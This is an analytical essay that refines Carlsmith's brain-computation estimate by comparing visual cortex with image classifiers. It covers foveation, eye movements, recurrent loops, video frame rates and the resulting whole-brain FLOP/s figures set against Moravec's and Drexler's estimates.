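The density of cones at the centre sets a rough limit on how finely the eye samples a scene. *High-Resolution Imaging of Cones and Retinal Arteries in Patients with Diabetes Mellitus* gives an average peak of 199,000 cones per square millimetre, or about 450 along each millimetre. One degree covers about 0.3 mm of retina, so the eye has roughly 130 cones per degree at its sharpest point. Suppose it sampled the whole visual field almost that finely, at 120 points per degree over 150 by 120 degrees:

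$$(150 \times 120) \times (120 \times 120) \approx 260 \text{ million points}$$

The true visual field is even wider, extending about 107 degrees to each side according to *Corrections to* (2024), a published correction to a review of peripheral vision.

Now suppose that sampling starts at the same 120 points per degree ($s_0$) but falls off as V1's magnification does. Adding up rings around the centre of gaze, out to a radius $R$ of 76 degrees to cover the same total area, gives

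$$N = \int_0^{R} 2\pi E \left(\frac{s_0}{1 + E/E_2}\right)^2 dE \approx 210{,}000 \text{ points}$$

The saving is about 1,200-fold. The next table sets both totals beside the optic nerve and a classifier's input, which come in different units.

| What is counted | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole field at central sharpness | 260 million | points |
| Whole field with V1's fall-off | 210,000 | points |
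| Output of one eye | 1 million | nerve fibres |
| Picture of 224 by 224 | 50,000 | pixels |
| The same picture | 150,000 | colour values |

A nerve fibre carries a stream of spikes that changes from moment to moment, and two fibres often respond to the same point, one when it brightens and the other when it darkens. A fibre is therefore not equivalent to a pixel or a colour value. If the roughly 800,000 midget cells all worked in such pairs, they would cover about 400,000 points. That is twice the estimate from V1's fall-off, as expected if sampling density falls off more gradually in the retina than in V1. The optic nerve has 20 times as many fibres as the picture has pixels and 7 times as many as it has colour values. Carlsmith's tenfold allowance for input size lies between these ratios.

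Uniform sharpness would require a lot of computation in a computer too. EfficientNet-B2 would need nearly 4 trillion FLOPs per pass to process a picture of 260 million pixels, about 3,800 times its usual amount.

Space in the brain limits how much of the visual field can be seen sharply. In *FOVI*, Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) calculated that if V1 processed the whole field in as much detail as the centre, it would be 1.2 metres long, about 25 times its actual length. A V1 of normal size with that detail throughout would cover a field only 3 degrees wide. This shows how much space the arrangement saves, but not that it evolved for that reason. In *Foveation*, a review of the subject, Pramod and Deza (2026) find virtually no direct evidence on its evolutionary origin and discuss other possible benefits, such as making recognition more robust to distorted images.

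### What the eye movements cost

A typical saccade lasts about 40 ms, so at three saccades a second the brain suppresses vision about 12% of the time. The brain also has to pick each target from a coarse peripheral view. According to Pramod and Deza, people doing everyday activities look more at what matters for the next step of the task than at what is most conspicuous. The choice of target therefore depends on goals and knowledge that a classifier doesn't have.

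After each saccade, the brain has to relate the new view to the earlier ones. It doesn't seem to do this by pasting sharp patches into one detailed internal picture. Viewers often miss even a large change to part of a scene if it happens while their eyes are moving or during a brief blank. This effect, called change blindness, may occur because viewers didn't keep the detail, or because they kept it but didn't compare it with the new view.

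Research on visual short-term memory also suggests that its capacity is small. Xu and Chun (2009) proposed that the visual system first selects about four objects by their positions and then fills in their details. In their brain scans, one part of the parietal lobe represented roughly four objects regardless of complexity. In another part, and in the object-selective region LOC, the number depended on how complex the objects were. These experiments studied short-term memory in general and didn't directly measure memory across saccades, so they only suggest what could survive one.

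Even during a fixation the eye drifts slightly, so a still photograph moves across the retina and its spatial detail becomes change over time. If the eye drifts at half a degree per second across fine stripes, 20 to a degree, 10 stripes pass each cone every second. With broad stripes, one to a degree, only one passes every two seconds. In the recordings that Lisech describes, the LGN cells that carry fine detail respond best at 10 to 15 cycles per second, so drift could strengthen their response to fine detail much more than their response to broad shading. A classifier doesn't need drift, because its input includes steady brightness directly, so this looks like a difference in how the two systems encode detail rather than in what they can recognise.

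### Networks that take several glances

Engineers have built networks with a sharp centre, a coarse periphery or both, and the more careful studies compare them with networks that receive the same number of evenly spaced samples. Blauch and colleagues sampled each picture according to the magnification formula and adapted DINOv3, a pretrained Vision Transformer, to accept the result. The foveated versions divide about 4,000 samples into 64 patches, whereas the standard version divides 50,000 pixels into 196 patches. To simulate several glances, they ran the network at randomly chosen points near the middle of the picture and averaged the scores.

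| Network and input | Glances | Billion FLOPs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, full resolution | 1 | 172 | 87.1% |
| Large, foveated | 1 | 58 | 84.4% |
| Large, foveated | 3 | 175 | 85.3% |
| Small, full resolution | 1 | 6.2 | 79.4% |
| Small, foveated | 1 | 2.0 | 70.0% |
| Small, evenly spaced samples | 1 | 2.0 | 69.3% |
| Small, foveated | 3 | 6.1 | 73.5% |
| Small, evenly spaced samples | 3 | 6.1 | 72.6% |

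The large foveated network keeps most of its accuracy with a third of the arithmetic, but nearly all of that saving comes from using fewer patches. Among the small networks, concentrating the samples at the centre adds less than one percentage point of accuracy over spacing them evenly. Three foveated glances take as much computation as one full-resolution pass and are less accurate, so there is no reason to use them on these pictures if the computer can run the full-resolution pass.

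However, Blauch and colleagues calculate that 20 glances at the low sampling rate need about a hundredth of the arithmetic of one pass over a larger picture, of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Most of the arithmetic for a picture that large goes into comparing its patches with one another.

Random glances waste effort on uninformative places. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, trained a system called AdaptiveNN to choose its own. It starts with a quick look at a shrunken copy of the picture and then examines small square patches at full resolution, one after another. After each patch it updates its summary of the scene:

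$$s_t = \Psi\big(s_{t-1},\, f(l_t)\big)$$

Here $l_t$ is the patch the system has just examined, $f$ is a network that extracts features from it, and $\Psi$ combines these features with the previous summary $s_{t-1}$. One small network uses the summary to pick the next patch. A second predicts how much another look would help, and the system stops when the expected gain is too small.

On ImageNet, AdaptiveNN needed much less computation than the same network designs without glances. It matched a standard transformer's 81.6% accuracy with 2.86 billion FLOPs per picture instead of 15.5 billion, and a standard convolutional network's 79.1% with 3.37 billion instead of 12.1 billion. However, EfficientNet-B2 achieves similar accuracy in a single pass with far less computation than AdaptiveNN, so for photographs of this kind, an efficient network design can save more computation than choosing where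 to look.

The two systems also carry different information from one glance to the next. AdaptiveNN keeps a learned summary, while Blauch and colleagues' network keeps only its scores for the 1,000 categories. In their pilot tests, averaging these scores across glances worked at least as well as more elaborate recurrent methods. Naming the main object seems to need very little memory across glances, unlike, say, working out the layout of a room.

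### Large vision models that zoom in

Vision-language models have revived interest in glances, because the computation they need rises steeply with image resolution and some questions depend on tiny details. *Foveated Reasoning* (Min, Valkov and colleagues, 2026) starts with Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion weights, and gives it a copy of each picture shrunk to 336 by 336 pixels. While composing its answer, the model can trigger a closer look. A small added network then selects a rectangle, and its full-resolution contents are added to the model's input. Training rewards correct answers and penalises large rectangles when the answer is right.

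| Test | Shrunken picture only | With closer looks | Original model, full resolution | Share of picture seen sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 55.1 | 83.3 | 90.4 | 25% |
| Text in photographs | 77.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 21% |
| General questions | 46.5 | 61.3 | 48.2 | 17% |

For documents, about two closer looks recovered most of the accuracy lost by shrinking the page. In the last row, the model with closer looks beat one that saw everything, so resolution can't explain the result. The most likely reason is that Min and colleagues trained their version on many more visual questions, while the other two columns show the original model. Some of the gain in the first two rows probably has the same cause. The penalty on large rectangles improved accuracy as well as reducing computation. Without it, the model looked at more of each document and its score fell to 74.8, perhaps because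 the extra detail was irrelevant and interfered with its answers.

Other recent systems vary the same idea. *LLMind* (2026) describes a way to redistribute the samples for an existing vision-language model, without retraining it, when the model is limited to 1% to 5% of the pixels. The system in *FAVE* (2026) adjusts the resolution and number of patches to the size of the region it selects. Pramod and Deza also cite work by Sun and colleagues in which adding a fovea and eye movements to the pretrained video network V-JEPA improved its physical reasoning.

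Pramod and Deza object that cutting out uniformly sharp rectangles is quite unlike moving a fovea through a scene whose periphery stays in view. They also distinguish foveation from attention in a transformer, which weights some patches more than others only after the network has received them all at full resolution. Such attention can mimic a preference for the centre, but it doesn't reduce the amount of input the network receives.

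### Where people look and what classifiers use

If classifiers and people recognise objects from the same parts of a picture, the difference in their input might matter less. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, using 45 people and 420 pictures from 12 categories, such as dogs, trains and beds. Each picture appeared to the left or right of where the person was looking, so the person had to make a saccade to it. In half the trials, the picture vanished after 150 ms and the person named its category. In the rest, it stayed for three seconds and the person rated it. The researchers recorded where the eyes rested during their first 150 ms on the picture.

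A classifier has no gaze, so researchers used GradCAM, which estimates how much each region of a picture contributed to the network's answer. They divided every picture into 16 blocks and checked whether the network's most important block was the one people had looked at. The blocks matched on 17.1% of pictures for vNet, a network whose units cover progressively larger areas from layer to layer, as neurons in the ventral stream do. They matched on 11.7% for ResNet18, a standard classifier trained on the same pictures. Picking blocks at random would produce a match on 6.25% of pictures.

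Random choice among all the blocks is too low a baseline, though, because people's average landing points fell almost entirely in the four central blocks. Choosing one of those four at random would match about a quarter of the time, more often than either network did. vNet's higher score may therefore reflect a bias towards the centre rather than better selection of the features that matter.

A model could be accurate without looking where people looked. People named 90.0% of the pictures correctly, vNet 76.4% and ResNet18 70.5%. A version of ResNet18 first trained on ImageNet scored 95.5%, but over longer viewing its maps differed more from people's than the other two models' maps did.

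AdaptiveNN gives a fairer comparison because it has to choose where to look. Wang and colleagues report that in many of their tests its choices were indistinguishable from people's. For example, it tended to look at faces and hands, although it had learned only to recognise objects. The need to recognise things in few glances may be enough to produce some human habits of looking.

### Photographs as ready-made fixations

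In a single glance at a picture, the eye takes a similar number of samples to a classifier, even though the retina has 100 million cells. The two differ mainly in how they spread those samples. Van Dyck and colleagues showed their pictures at 11.5 degrees across, and at that size a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 19 pixels per degree. By the magnification formula, an eye fixed on the middle of the picture samples it about six times as finely as the classifier at the centre of gaze, equally finely about 4 degrees out, and more coarsely beyond that. Within the largest circle that fits in the picture, the eye takes about 70,000 samples and the classifier about 39,000.

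The bigger difference is that a photographer has already found the object, moved to a suitable distance and put it near the middle of the frame. Whoever prepares the data set often crops the edges as well. Van Dyck and colleagues cropped each picture to its central square and discarded any that showed objects from more than one of their categories. A person standing in a street has to find, approach and center objects by moving their eyes, head and feet.

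Several results suggest that this framing makes the classifier's task easier. Blauch and colleagues trained some networks on small crops, each covering a fifth of the picture. After 20 glances, the networks that sampled evenly did better with small crops than with whole pictures, while the foveated networks did equally well with both. Cropping thus gave the evenly sampled networks some of the benefit of a fovea. The foveated networks' advantage on whole pictures probably came partly from objects being near the middle. However, letting the glances range more widely improved accuracy, which a simple preference for the centre wouldn't explain.

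Min and colleagues' model used few or no closer looks when one large object filled the middle of the picture. Wang and colleagues found that choosing where to look cut computation by a factor of 4 to 8 on standard recognition tests, but by a factor of 28 when the task was to recognise signs in road scenes filmed from moving cars. A driving scene of 900 by 1,600 pixels has 29 times as many pixels as a classifier's usual input, and most of them are irrelevant to recognising the sign.

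A framed photograph is a reasonable substitute for a well-aimed fixation. Leaving out the search for where to look therefore matters little if the classifier models only core object recognition, which starts once the eyes have landed on something. The omission matters more if the classifier models visual cortex as a whole, because visual cortex also supplies the coarse view of the surroundings that the brain uses to choose its next target.

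## How each gap changes the estimate of computation per second

Carlsmith's calculation starts with EfficientNet-B2 classifying ten pictures a second at 1e9 FLOPs each, or 1e10 FLOP/s. Loops, moving scenes and eye movements change either the number of operations per picture or the number of pictures per second. Most of these gaps change the estimate by a factor of ten or less. Multiplying the factors together gives a much larger change, but it counts the same work several times.

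### A factor for each gap

The table shows how much each gap would multiply the 1e10 FLOP/s if it were the only correction.

| Gap | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 1 | 5 | The classifier's many layers already do the work of the loops | Every picture needs five passes |
| Moving scenes | 1.4 | 6 | Ten full-size frames a second, plus 60 small ones to follow motion | 60 full-size frames a second |
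| Eye movements | 0.4 | 1 | The eyes deliver four new views a second | The eyes deliver ten new views a second |
| Size of the input | 2 | 10 | A fixation on a photograph takes nearly twice as many samples as a classifier does | Carlsmith's allowance for the optic nerve's million fibres |
| Unusual images | 1 | 100 | The classifier only has to match people on ordinary photographs | Carlsmith's allowance for BiT-L, a larger and more robust network |
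| Longer latency | 1 | 1 | A delay adds no operations | A delay adds no operations |

Video at 30 frames a second would give a factor of 3. The factor of 10 for input size is high even as a comparison with the optic nerve, because it assumes a typical classifier's image size. EfficientNet-B2 takes larger images, with about 203,000 colour values each, so its ratio is about 5.

Multiplying the baseline by all the low values leaves it almost unchanged, at 1.1e10 FLOP/s. Multiplying it by all the high values raises it 30,000-fold, to 3e14 FLOP/s. If the classifier matches 1% of visual cortex, as in the middle row of Carlsmith's table, the high values give 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is above 1e17, the top of Carlsmith's main range, but no viewer or network would need all of these factors at once.

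### Loops and video share the same passes

Moving scenes and eye movements both determine how many new views the system receives each second, so an estimate can use only one of these factors.

The computation needed for loops and for video also overlaps, because a network with loops can take in a new frame before it finishes the last one. At each step, a layer can combine forward input from the newest frame with lateral and feedback input from the previous step, so the same update handles the new frame and continues processing earlier ones. This can take fewer than the 300 passes per second needed to run five separate steps for each of 60 frames.

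The speed of signals between areas sets a rough ceiling on the estimate. If V1, V2, V4, posterior IT and anterior IT each correspond to a fifth of the classifier's arithmetic and update every 10 ms, about the time a signal takes to reach the next area, together they do the equivalent of 100 passes a second, or 1e11 FLOP/s. That is ten times the baseline, whereas multiplying the high factors for loops and video gives thirty times. Loops within an area can be faster than 10 ms, but each fifth of the classifier contains several layers, so the ceiling already allows for some of this faster processing.

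This ceiling assumes that loops add no arithmetic. In the small network that Spoerer and colleagues built in 2017, each later step took about six times as many multiplications as a forward pass through the same layers without loops. At that ratio, the ceiling would rise to about 6e11 FLOP/s. However, when Spoerer and colleagues later compared networks that used equal amounts of arithmetic, the ones with loops were no more accurate. If only accuracy matters, an engineer could use the same arithmetic for extra layers, or choose a more efficient design such as EfficientNet.

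The adjustments for input size and frame rate overlap because the eye's signals carry fine detail at a low rate and fast changes at low resolution. A program that processes full detail at 60 frames a second therefore does more computation than is needed to process those signals.

### Fast streams and hard pictures

In a stream of ten pictures a second, each picture cuts short the late processing of the one before. Based on timings from monkeys, anterior IT begins to respond to a picture 100 ms after it appears and to the next picture 100 ms later. This interval is long enough for IT to identify the object in a typical challenge image, which it does about 145 ms after the image appears. It is often too short for partly hidden objects, whose distinguishing responses can come 50 to 100 ms later than those of fully visible objects.

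In Ollikka and colleagues' results, people scored 70% on unusual poses at 40 ms, 88% at 150 ms and 99% with no time limit. At 100 ms per picture, they would probably score between 70% and 88%, well below their score with no time limit. An estimate can therefore use a rate of ten pictures a second or nearly perfect accuracy on hard pictures, but it shouldn't combine them.

Carlsmith's baseline already mixes rapid and unhurried recognition to some extent. The rate of ten a second is for rapid recognition, but the 94.9% accuracy that makes EfficientNet-B2 "human-level" comes from an annotator working without that time pressure. Carlsmith acknowledges that people take much longer than a tenth of a second to label an ImageNet picture. The annotator had to choose among 1,000 categories, many of them obscure, so some of the extra time went into remembering names, which has little to do with vision.

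Speed and late processing conflict only partly. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues found that early visual cortex again carried information about a picture after later pictures had arrived, so the processing of successive pictures can overlap to some extent. If the overlap were perfect, people could keep up the full rate without losing any late processing, but accuracy drops under masking, which suggests that the overlap is imperfect.

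### Layers that have already paid for the loops

Unrolling a loop does not change the amount of arithmetic, so a deep classifier's operation count may already include the loops that a smaller network would need. Multiplying that count by the number of steps would then count the loops twice.

EfficientNet-B2 has several times as many layers as AlexNet, the network whose mistakes define the challenge images, so its 1e9 FLOPs probably include some of the computation that recurrent loops do in visual cortex. They don't include all of it, since networks about as accurate as EfficientNet-B2 still failed on some of those images.

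Carlsmith's factor of 100 may cover much of the remainder. He bases it on the amount of computation used by BiT-L, which does better on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs lose 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet. BiT-L includes the correct answer in its top five for 80% of these pictures, about 25 points above the previous record. People also recognise objects in odd positions better when they have more time. If BiT-L handles these objects by using more layers and more maps, the factor of 100 already includes the computation that loops might do in the brain, and a further factor for loops would count it twice.

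The factor of 100 also includes computation that has little to do with robustness. BiT-L is a widened version of ResNet-152, an older and less efficient design. In Tan and Le's comparison, plain ResNet-152 uses 11 billion FLOPs per picture, 11 times as many as EfficientNet-B2, and is less accurate on ImageNet (77.8% against 80.1%). A factor of about ten may therefore come from the design. BiT-L's training set was also exceptionally large, and extra training pictures can make a network more robust without adding computation to each pass. The increase in computation needed for robustness could be closer to a factor of 10 than 100.

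An estimate can also count a gap twice by including it in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose that much of V1's activity comes from feedback, which the classifier lacks. The estimate could lower $s$, the share of the brain that the classifier matches, to exclude the feedback. Or it could keep $s$ the same and raise $k$, the factor by which the classifier must grow, so that the larger network also does what the feedback does. Either change could be right, but making both raises the total twice for the same gap. Carlsmith's table combines smaller shares with larger growth factors, so its high row may double-count to some degree. But Carlsmith presents the rows as rough combinations of guesses and doesn't say which gaps each number covers.

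### A second of four fixations

Counting fixations avoids the conflict between rate and late processing. At four fixations a second, each view lasts about 250 ms. The cortical part of one pass takes 40 to 60 ms, so a fixation leaves time for about five passes in succession:

$$4 \text{ fixations} \times 5 \text{ steps} \times 10^9 \text{ FLOPs} = 2 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Each view gets five times as much processing, but there are fewer views, so this total is only twice the baseline. The next table compares it with estimates based on other ways of describing a second of seeing.

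| Description of one second | Passes | FLOP/s | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixations, one pass each | 4 | 4e9 | 0.4 |
| Ten unrelated pictures, one pass each | 10 | 1e10 | 1 |
| Four fixations, five steps each | 20 | 2e10 | 2 |
| Sixty video frames, one pass each | 60 | 6e10 | 6 |
| Every area updating every 10 ms | 100 | 1e11 | 10 |

The number of steps is the weakest part of the fixation figure. Three fixations with three steps each would take 9 passes, slightly fewer than the baseline. If every later step took six times as much computation as a forward pass, as in Spoerer and colleagues' small network, four fixations with five steps each would take the equivalent of 100 passes. The fixation figure also leaves out motion during a fixation. Processing 60 quarter-size frames a second to follow coarse motion would add the equivalent of about four passes, bringing the total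 to 24.

### Why latency adds nothing

The time a picture spends in the system doesn't by itself change the number of operations per second. Suppose a classifier uses 1e10 FLOP/s, takes 100 ms per picture and handles ten pictures a second, one after another. A slower version takes 200 ms per picture but works on two at once. Each picture uses 5e9 FLOP/s for twice as long, and the two in progress together still use 1e10 FLOP/s.

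Longer latency raises the estimate only if it reflects more computation. Challenge images lag behind control images by 30 ms, which is enough time for about one loop between neighbouring areas. That loop would add roughly 40% to the computation in a pass. About one in five of Kar and colleagues' images were challenge images, so if only those needed the loop, the average computation per image would rise by 8%. If the delay came from slow wiring or from neurons waiting for input, it would add no computation. If such a delay also held up processing of the next image, the system would handle fewer images per second and the FLOP/s estimate would fall.

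### The cost of a picture in 2026

Recent comparisons of networks with about the same accuracy give little sign that newer classifiers would lower the baseline, which uses a network from 2019. The newer figures in this table come from three 2026 papers, *Vision KAN*, *Beyond MACs* and *LiAuto-MindViT*.

| Network | Comparison | ImageNet accuracy | Billion operations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
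| EfficientNet-B2 | Tan and Le | 80.1% | 1.0 |
| EfficientFormerV2-S2 | *Beyond MACs* (2026) | 80.4% | 1.25 |
| FastViT-SA12 | *Beyond MACs* | 80.6% | 1.9 |
| ViK-Base | *Vision KAN* (2026) | 80.3% | 3.2 |
| EfficientVMamba-B | *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) | 80.1% | 4.0 |

ViK-Base is from 2026, and the two networks from *Beyond MACs* are from 2023. At ten pictures a second, the newer networks in the table would need between 1.25e10 and 4e10 FLOP/s, so switching to one of them would raise the estimate slightly. EfficientNet-B2 remains a good choice for finding a low operation count.

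Accuracy at a given size has improved a little. *Simultaneously Boosting Efficiency and Capability for Linear Attention via Adaptive Channel Compression* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 5.8 million weights that classifies 79.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 79.1% for EfficientNet-B1, which has 7.8 million weights. But the number of weights is only a loose guide to how much arithmetic a network does, because a layer can apply the same weights at thousands of positions.

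The counts haven't fallen further partly because engineers often care more about speed on real hardware, and a network that performs more operations can be faster. FastViT-SA12 performs 55% more operations than EfficientFormerV2-S2, but *Beyond MACs* reports that it processes 1,075 pictures a second on a graphics card, compared with 468 for EfficientFormerV2-S2. On an ARM processor, the type found in most phones, FastViT-SA12 is slower.

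The estimate also depends on what counts as one FLOP. Guan and colleagues, like Tan and Le, count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one FLOP, whereas Carlsmith counts them as two. By Carlsmith's definition, a pass of EfficientNet-B2 takes about 2e9 FLOPs and the baseline is 2e10 FLOP/s. Correcting the unit therefore doubles the estimate, as does replacing ten single passes with four fixations of five steps each.

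Carlsmith mentions a possible correction that would lower the estimate. In many networks, a large share of the multiplications are by zero, 50% to 98% according to a white paper from the chip company Cerebras. Skipping them would reduce the computation by a factor of 2 to 50. The reduction would probably be small for EfficientNet, whose units rarely output exactly zero.

### Two totals for the whole brain

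A whole-brain estimate needs three numbers:

$$\text{brain FLOP/s} = \frac{c \times p}{s}$$

Here $c$ is the number of FLOPs per pass, $p$ is the number of passes per second, and $s$ is the share of the brain that the network matches. The growth factor $k$ is now part of $c$. Both scenarios below use the share from Carlsmith's middle row, 1% of visual cortex.

The first scenario uses four fixations a second with five steps each. It doubles the computation of EfficientNet-B2 to allow for the eye's larger number of samples, and assumes the repeated steps are enough to handle hard pictures. The second runs a network the size of BiT-L on every frame of a 60-frame video, with no savings between frames. It adds no factor for loops because the larger network's layers already account for that computation.

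| | Fixations with loops | Large classifier on video |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per pass ($c$) | 2e9 | 1e11 |
| Passes per second ($p$) | 20 | 60 |
| FLOP/s for the matched part | 4e10 | 6e12 |
| Share of the brain ($s$) | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Whole-brain FLOP/s | 4e13 to 4e14 | 6e15 to 6e16 |

Carlsmith's middle row, at 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, lies between the two scenarios, which differ by a factor of 150. The computation per pass accounts for a factor of 50 and the number of passes for a factor of 3. The estimate therefore depends much more on how large a network has to be to match a person than on how often it runs.

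The second scenario could also justify assuming that the network matches a larger share of visual cortex. A network that recognises objects in unusual settings and keeps up with a moving scene probably does more of visual cortex's work than EfficientNet-B2 does with ten stills. If it matched 10% instead of 1%, the total would fall to between 6e14 and 6e15. However, a higher frame rate would justify a larger share only if the network also combined frames, because running a classifier on every frame doesn't make it represent motion.

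Both scenarios stay within Carlsmith's main range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. With the smallest share in the table, the estimate would exceed 1e17 only if the matched part used more than 1e13 FLOP/s, or 1,000 times the baseline. The timing gaps alone can't produce that increase, since even continuous updating every 10 ms multiplies the computation by only ten.

These corrections also have little effect on the figure people most often take from Carlsmith's report, 1e15 FLOP/s, because he based it mainly on his estimates of the signalling between neurons, not on the classifier. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still adopts that number.

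### Frame rates in other estimates

Other writers who scaled up from vision programs also chose ten pictures a second, for different reasons or for none that they state.

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computation from the retina's. Each of the retina's million output fibres signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one of these, so it needs 100 million instructions for a whole image and a billion instructions a second for ten images a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

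Moravec used ten frames a second because people stop seeing separate frames at about that rate, but he knew that they can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Ten is particularly doubtful here because the job includes detecting motion, and matching people at that takes more than 60 frames a second. At 60 frames a second, Moravec's total would be 6e14.

Eric Drexler (2019), in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls ten frames a second "human-like" without giving a source. He uses Google's Inception network, which at that rate needs about 1e10 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's baseline. He assumes that visual cortex makes up at least 10% of the brain and that the network does the equivalent of 1% of visual cortex's work. The network is then equivalent to a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain would need 1e13 FLOP/s. This is lower than Carlsmith's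 middle row mainly because Drexler includes no factor for reaching fully human performance. Multiplying by Carlsmith's factor of 100 would give 1e15.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, also runs its classifier ten times a second. It uses CoAtNet-7, a very large network that needs 2.6e12 FLOPs per picture, and treats it as equivalent to all of V1. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives

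$$2.6 \times 10^{12} \times 10 \times \frac{86 \times 10^9}{280 \times 10^6} \approx 8 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Scaling by volume instead would give about a third of that, since V1 has about 1% of the brain's volume but only 0.3% of its neurons. The post then lists what the comparison leaves out, including eye movements, motion, three-dimensional structure and the eye's higher resolution, and concludes that the initial assumption of a fully matched brain region doesn't hold.

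| Estimate | Operations per picture | Pictures per second | Scaling to the whole brain | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1e8 instructions | 10 | 100,000 | 1e14 instructions |
| Drexler | 1e9 FLOPs | 10 | 1,000 | 1e13 FLOPs |
| LessWrong post | 2.6e12 FLOPs | 10 | 307 | 8e15 FLOPs |
| Carlsmith's middle row | 1e11 FLOPs | 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1e15 to 1e16 FLOPs |

The agreement on ten pictures per second is weak evidence that ten is right, because the estimates aren't independent measurements of the rate. The choice of rate also has little influence on the results. Replacing 10 with 60 would change each total only sixfold, while the highest and lowest figures for computation per picture differ by a factor of 26,000, though Moravec's program does a much simpler job.

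### Matching performance or matching the process

How much the gaps matter also depends on what the computer has to match. Carlsmith requires only that it perform tasks as well as the brain does, so it doesn't need to have loops or make the same mistakes as people. By this standard, recordings of late activity in IT affect the estimate only if that activity lets the animal do something that a network using less computation can't.

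The retina shows how much the standard can matter. Moravec's program detects edges and motion, which is part of the retina's job, with about 1e9 instructions per second. Researchers have also trained networks to predict the exact responses of the retina's output cells. Carlsmith calculates that running those networks for the whole retina would take roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. Part of the difference is because Moravec's program leaves out other things the retina does, such as adapting to changes in light. The networks may also be larger than necessary. But some of the difference probably comes from the stricter standard of reproducing the cells' responses.

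Carlsmith makes a similar point about a computer chip, the Nvidia V100. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation for each of its 2e10 transistors at each of its 1e9 clock ticks per second, which gives 2e19 operations per second. The chip can actually perform about 1e14 FLOP/s, so that count would overstate its useful capacity by a factor of 200,000.

Task performance is a sensible standard for estimating the network's computation, $c \times p$, but it doesn't determine the share $s$. To estimate $s$, Carlsmith needs to know how much of the brain's activity goes into the network's task. That depends on how the brain does the task, which raises the objection in Carlsmith's question about what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow can move a load as well as a horse can, but no identifiable part of the horse's legs does just what the wheelbarrow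 does.

Recordings suggest that visual cortex may be hard to divide in this way. Carlsmith describes a study in which the same neurons in mouse V1 represented both the picture on a screen and the mouse's movements. In another, V1 responded differently to identical landmarks depending on where the mouse was in a virtual corridor. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Shim thinks the human visual system extracts different information from the same input depending on the person's goal. Researchers also disagree about the sense, if any, in which networks trained on a task are models of the visual system, according to Open Philanthropy's notes from the conversation with Storrs.

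Drexler argues that the share is uncertain but has limits. He defines it as the neural activity that a brain would need to do the machine's task, divided by all of the brain's activity at that moment. For the early visual processing that most resembles a classifier's, he finds it hard to defend a share above a tenth or below a thousandth. He also applies the method to other abilities. A speech recogniser that needs 1e9 FLOP/s, matched to a thousandth of the brain, gives 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation program that needs 1e11 FLOP/s, matched to a hundredth, gives 1e13. Anyone who concludes that the brain needs more than 1e15 FLOP/s would have to believe that all of these tasks take up implausibly small fractions of it.

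This is a reasonable reply to someone who accepts that the share exists and doubts only its size. It is less effective against the wheelbarrow objection, because the limits assume that classifier-like processing is a separable part of what visual cortex does. The agreement between tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Drexler chose all three shares by judgement. The programs may also be doing simpler tasks than people do. For instance, a program may be able to translate a sentence well enough to pass as human work without the understanding a human translator brings to it.

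A network that did everything visual cortex does would reduce the problem, because its share of the brain would come from anatomy, with no guess about how much of the tissue's activity belongs to the task. V-JEPA 2 doesn't do all of that, but it illustrates the arithmetic. At ten frames a second it needs about 2.4e12 multiplications a second, 240 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. If it did everything visual cortex does, and visual cortex is 1% to 10% of the brain, the whole brain would need 2.4e13 to 2.4e14 operations a second. That is less than Carlsmith's middle estimate, even though V-JEPA 2 needs far more computation, because it would account for a hundred times as much of the brain.
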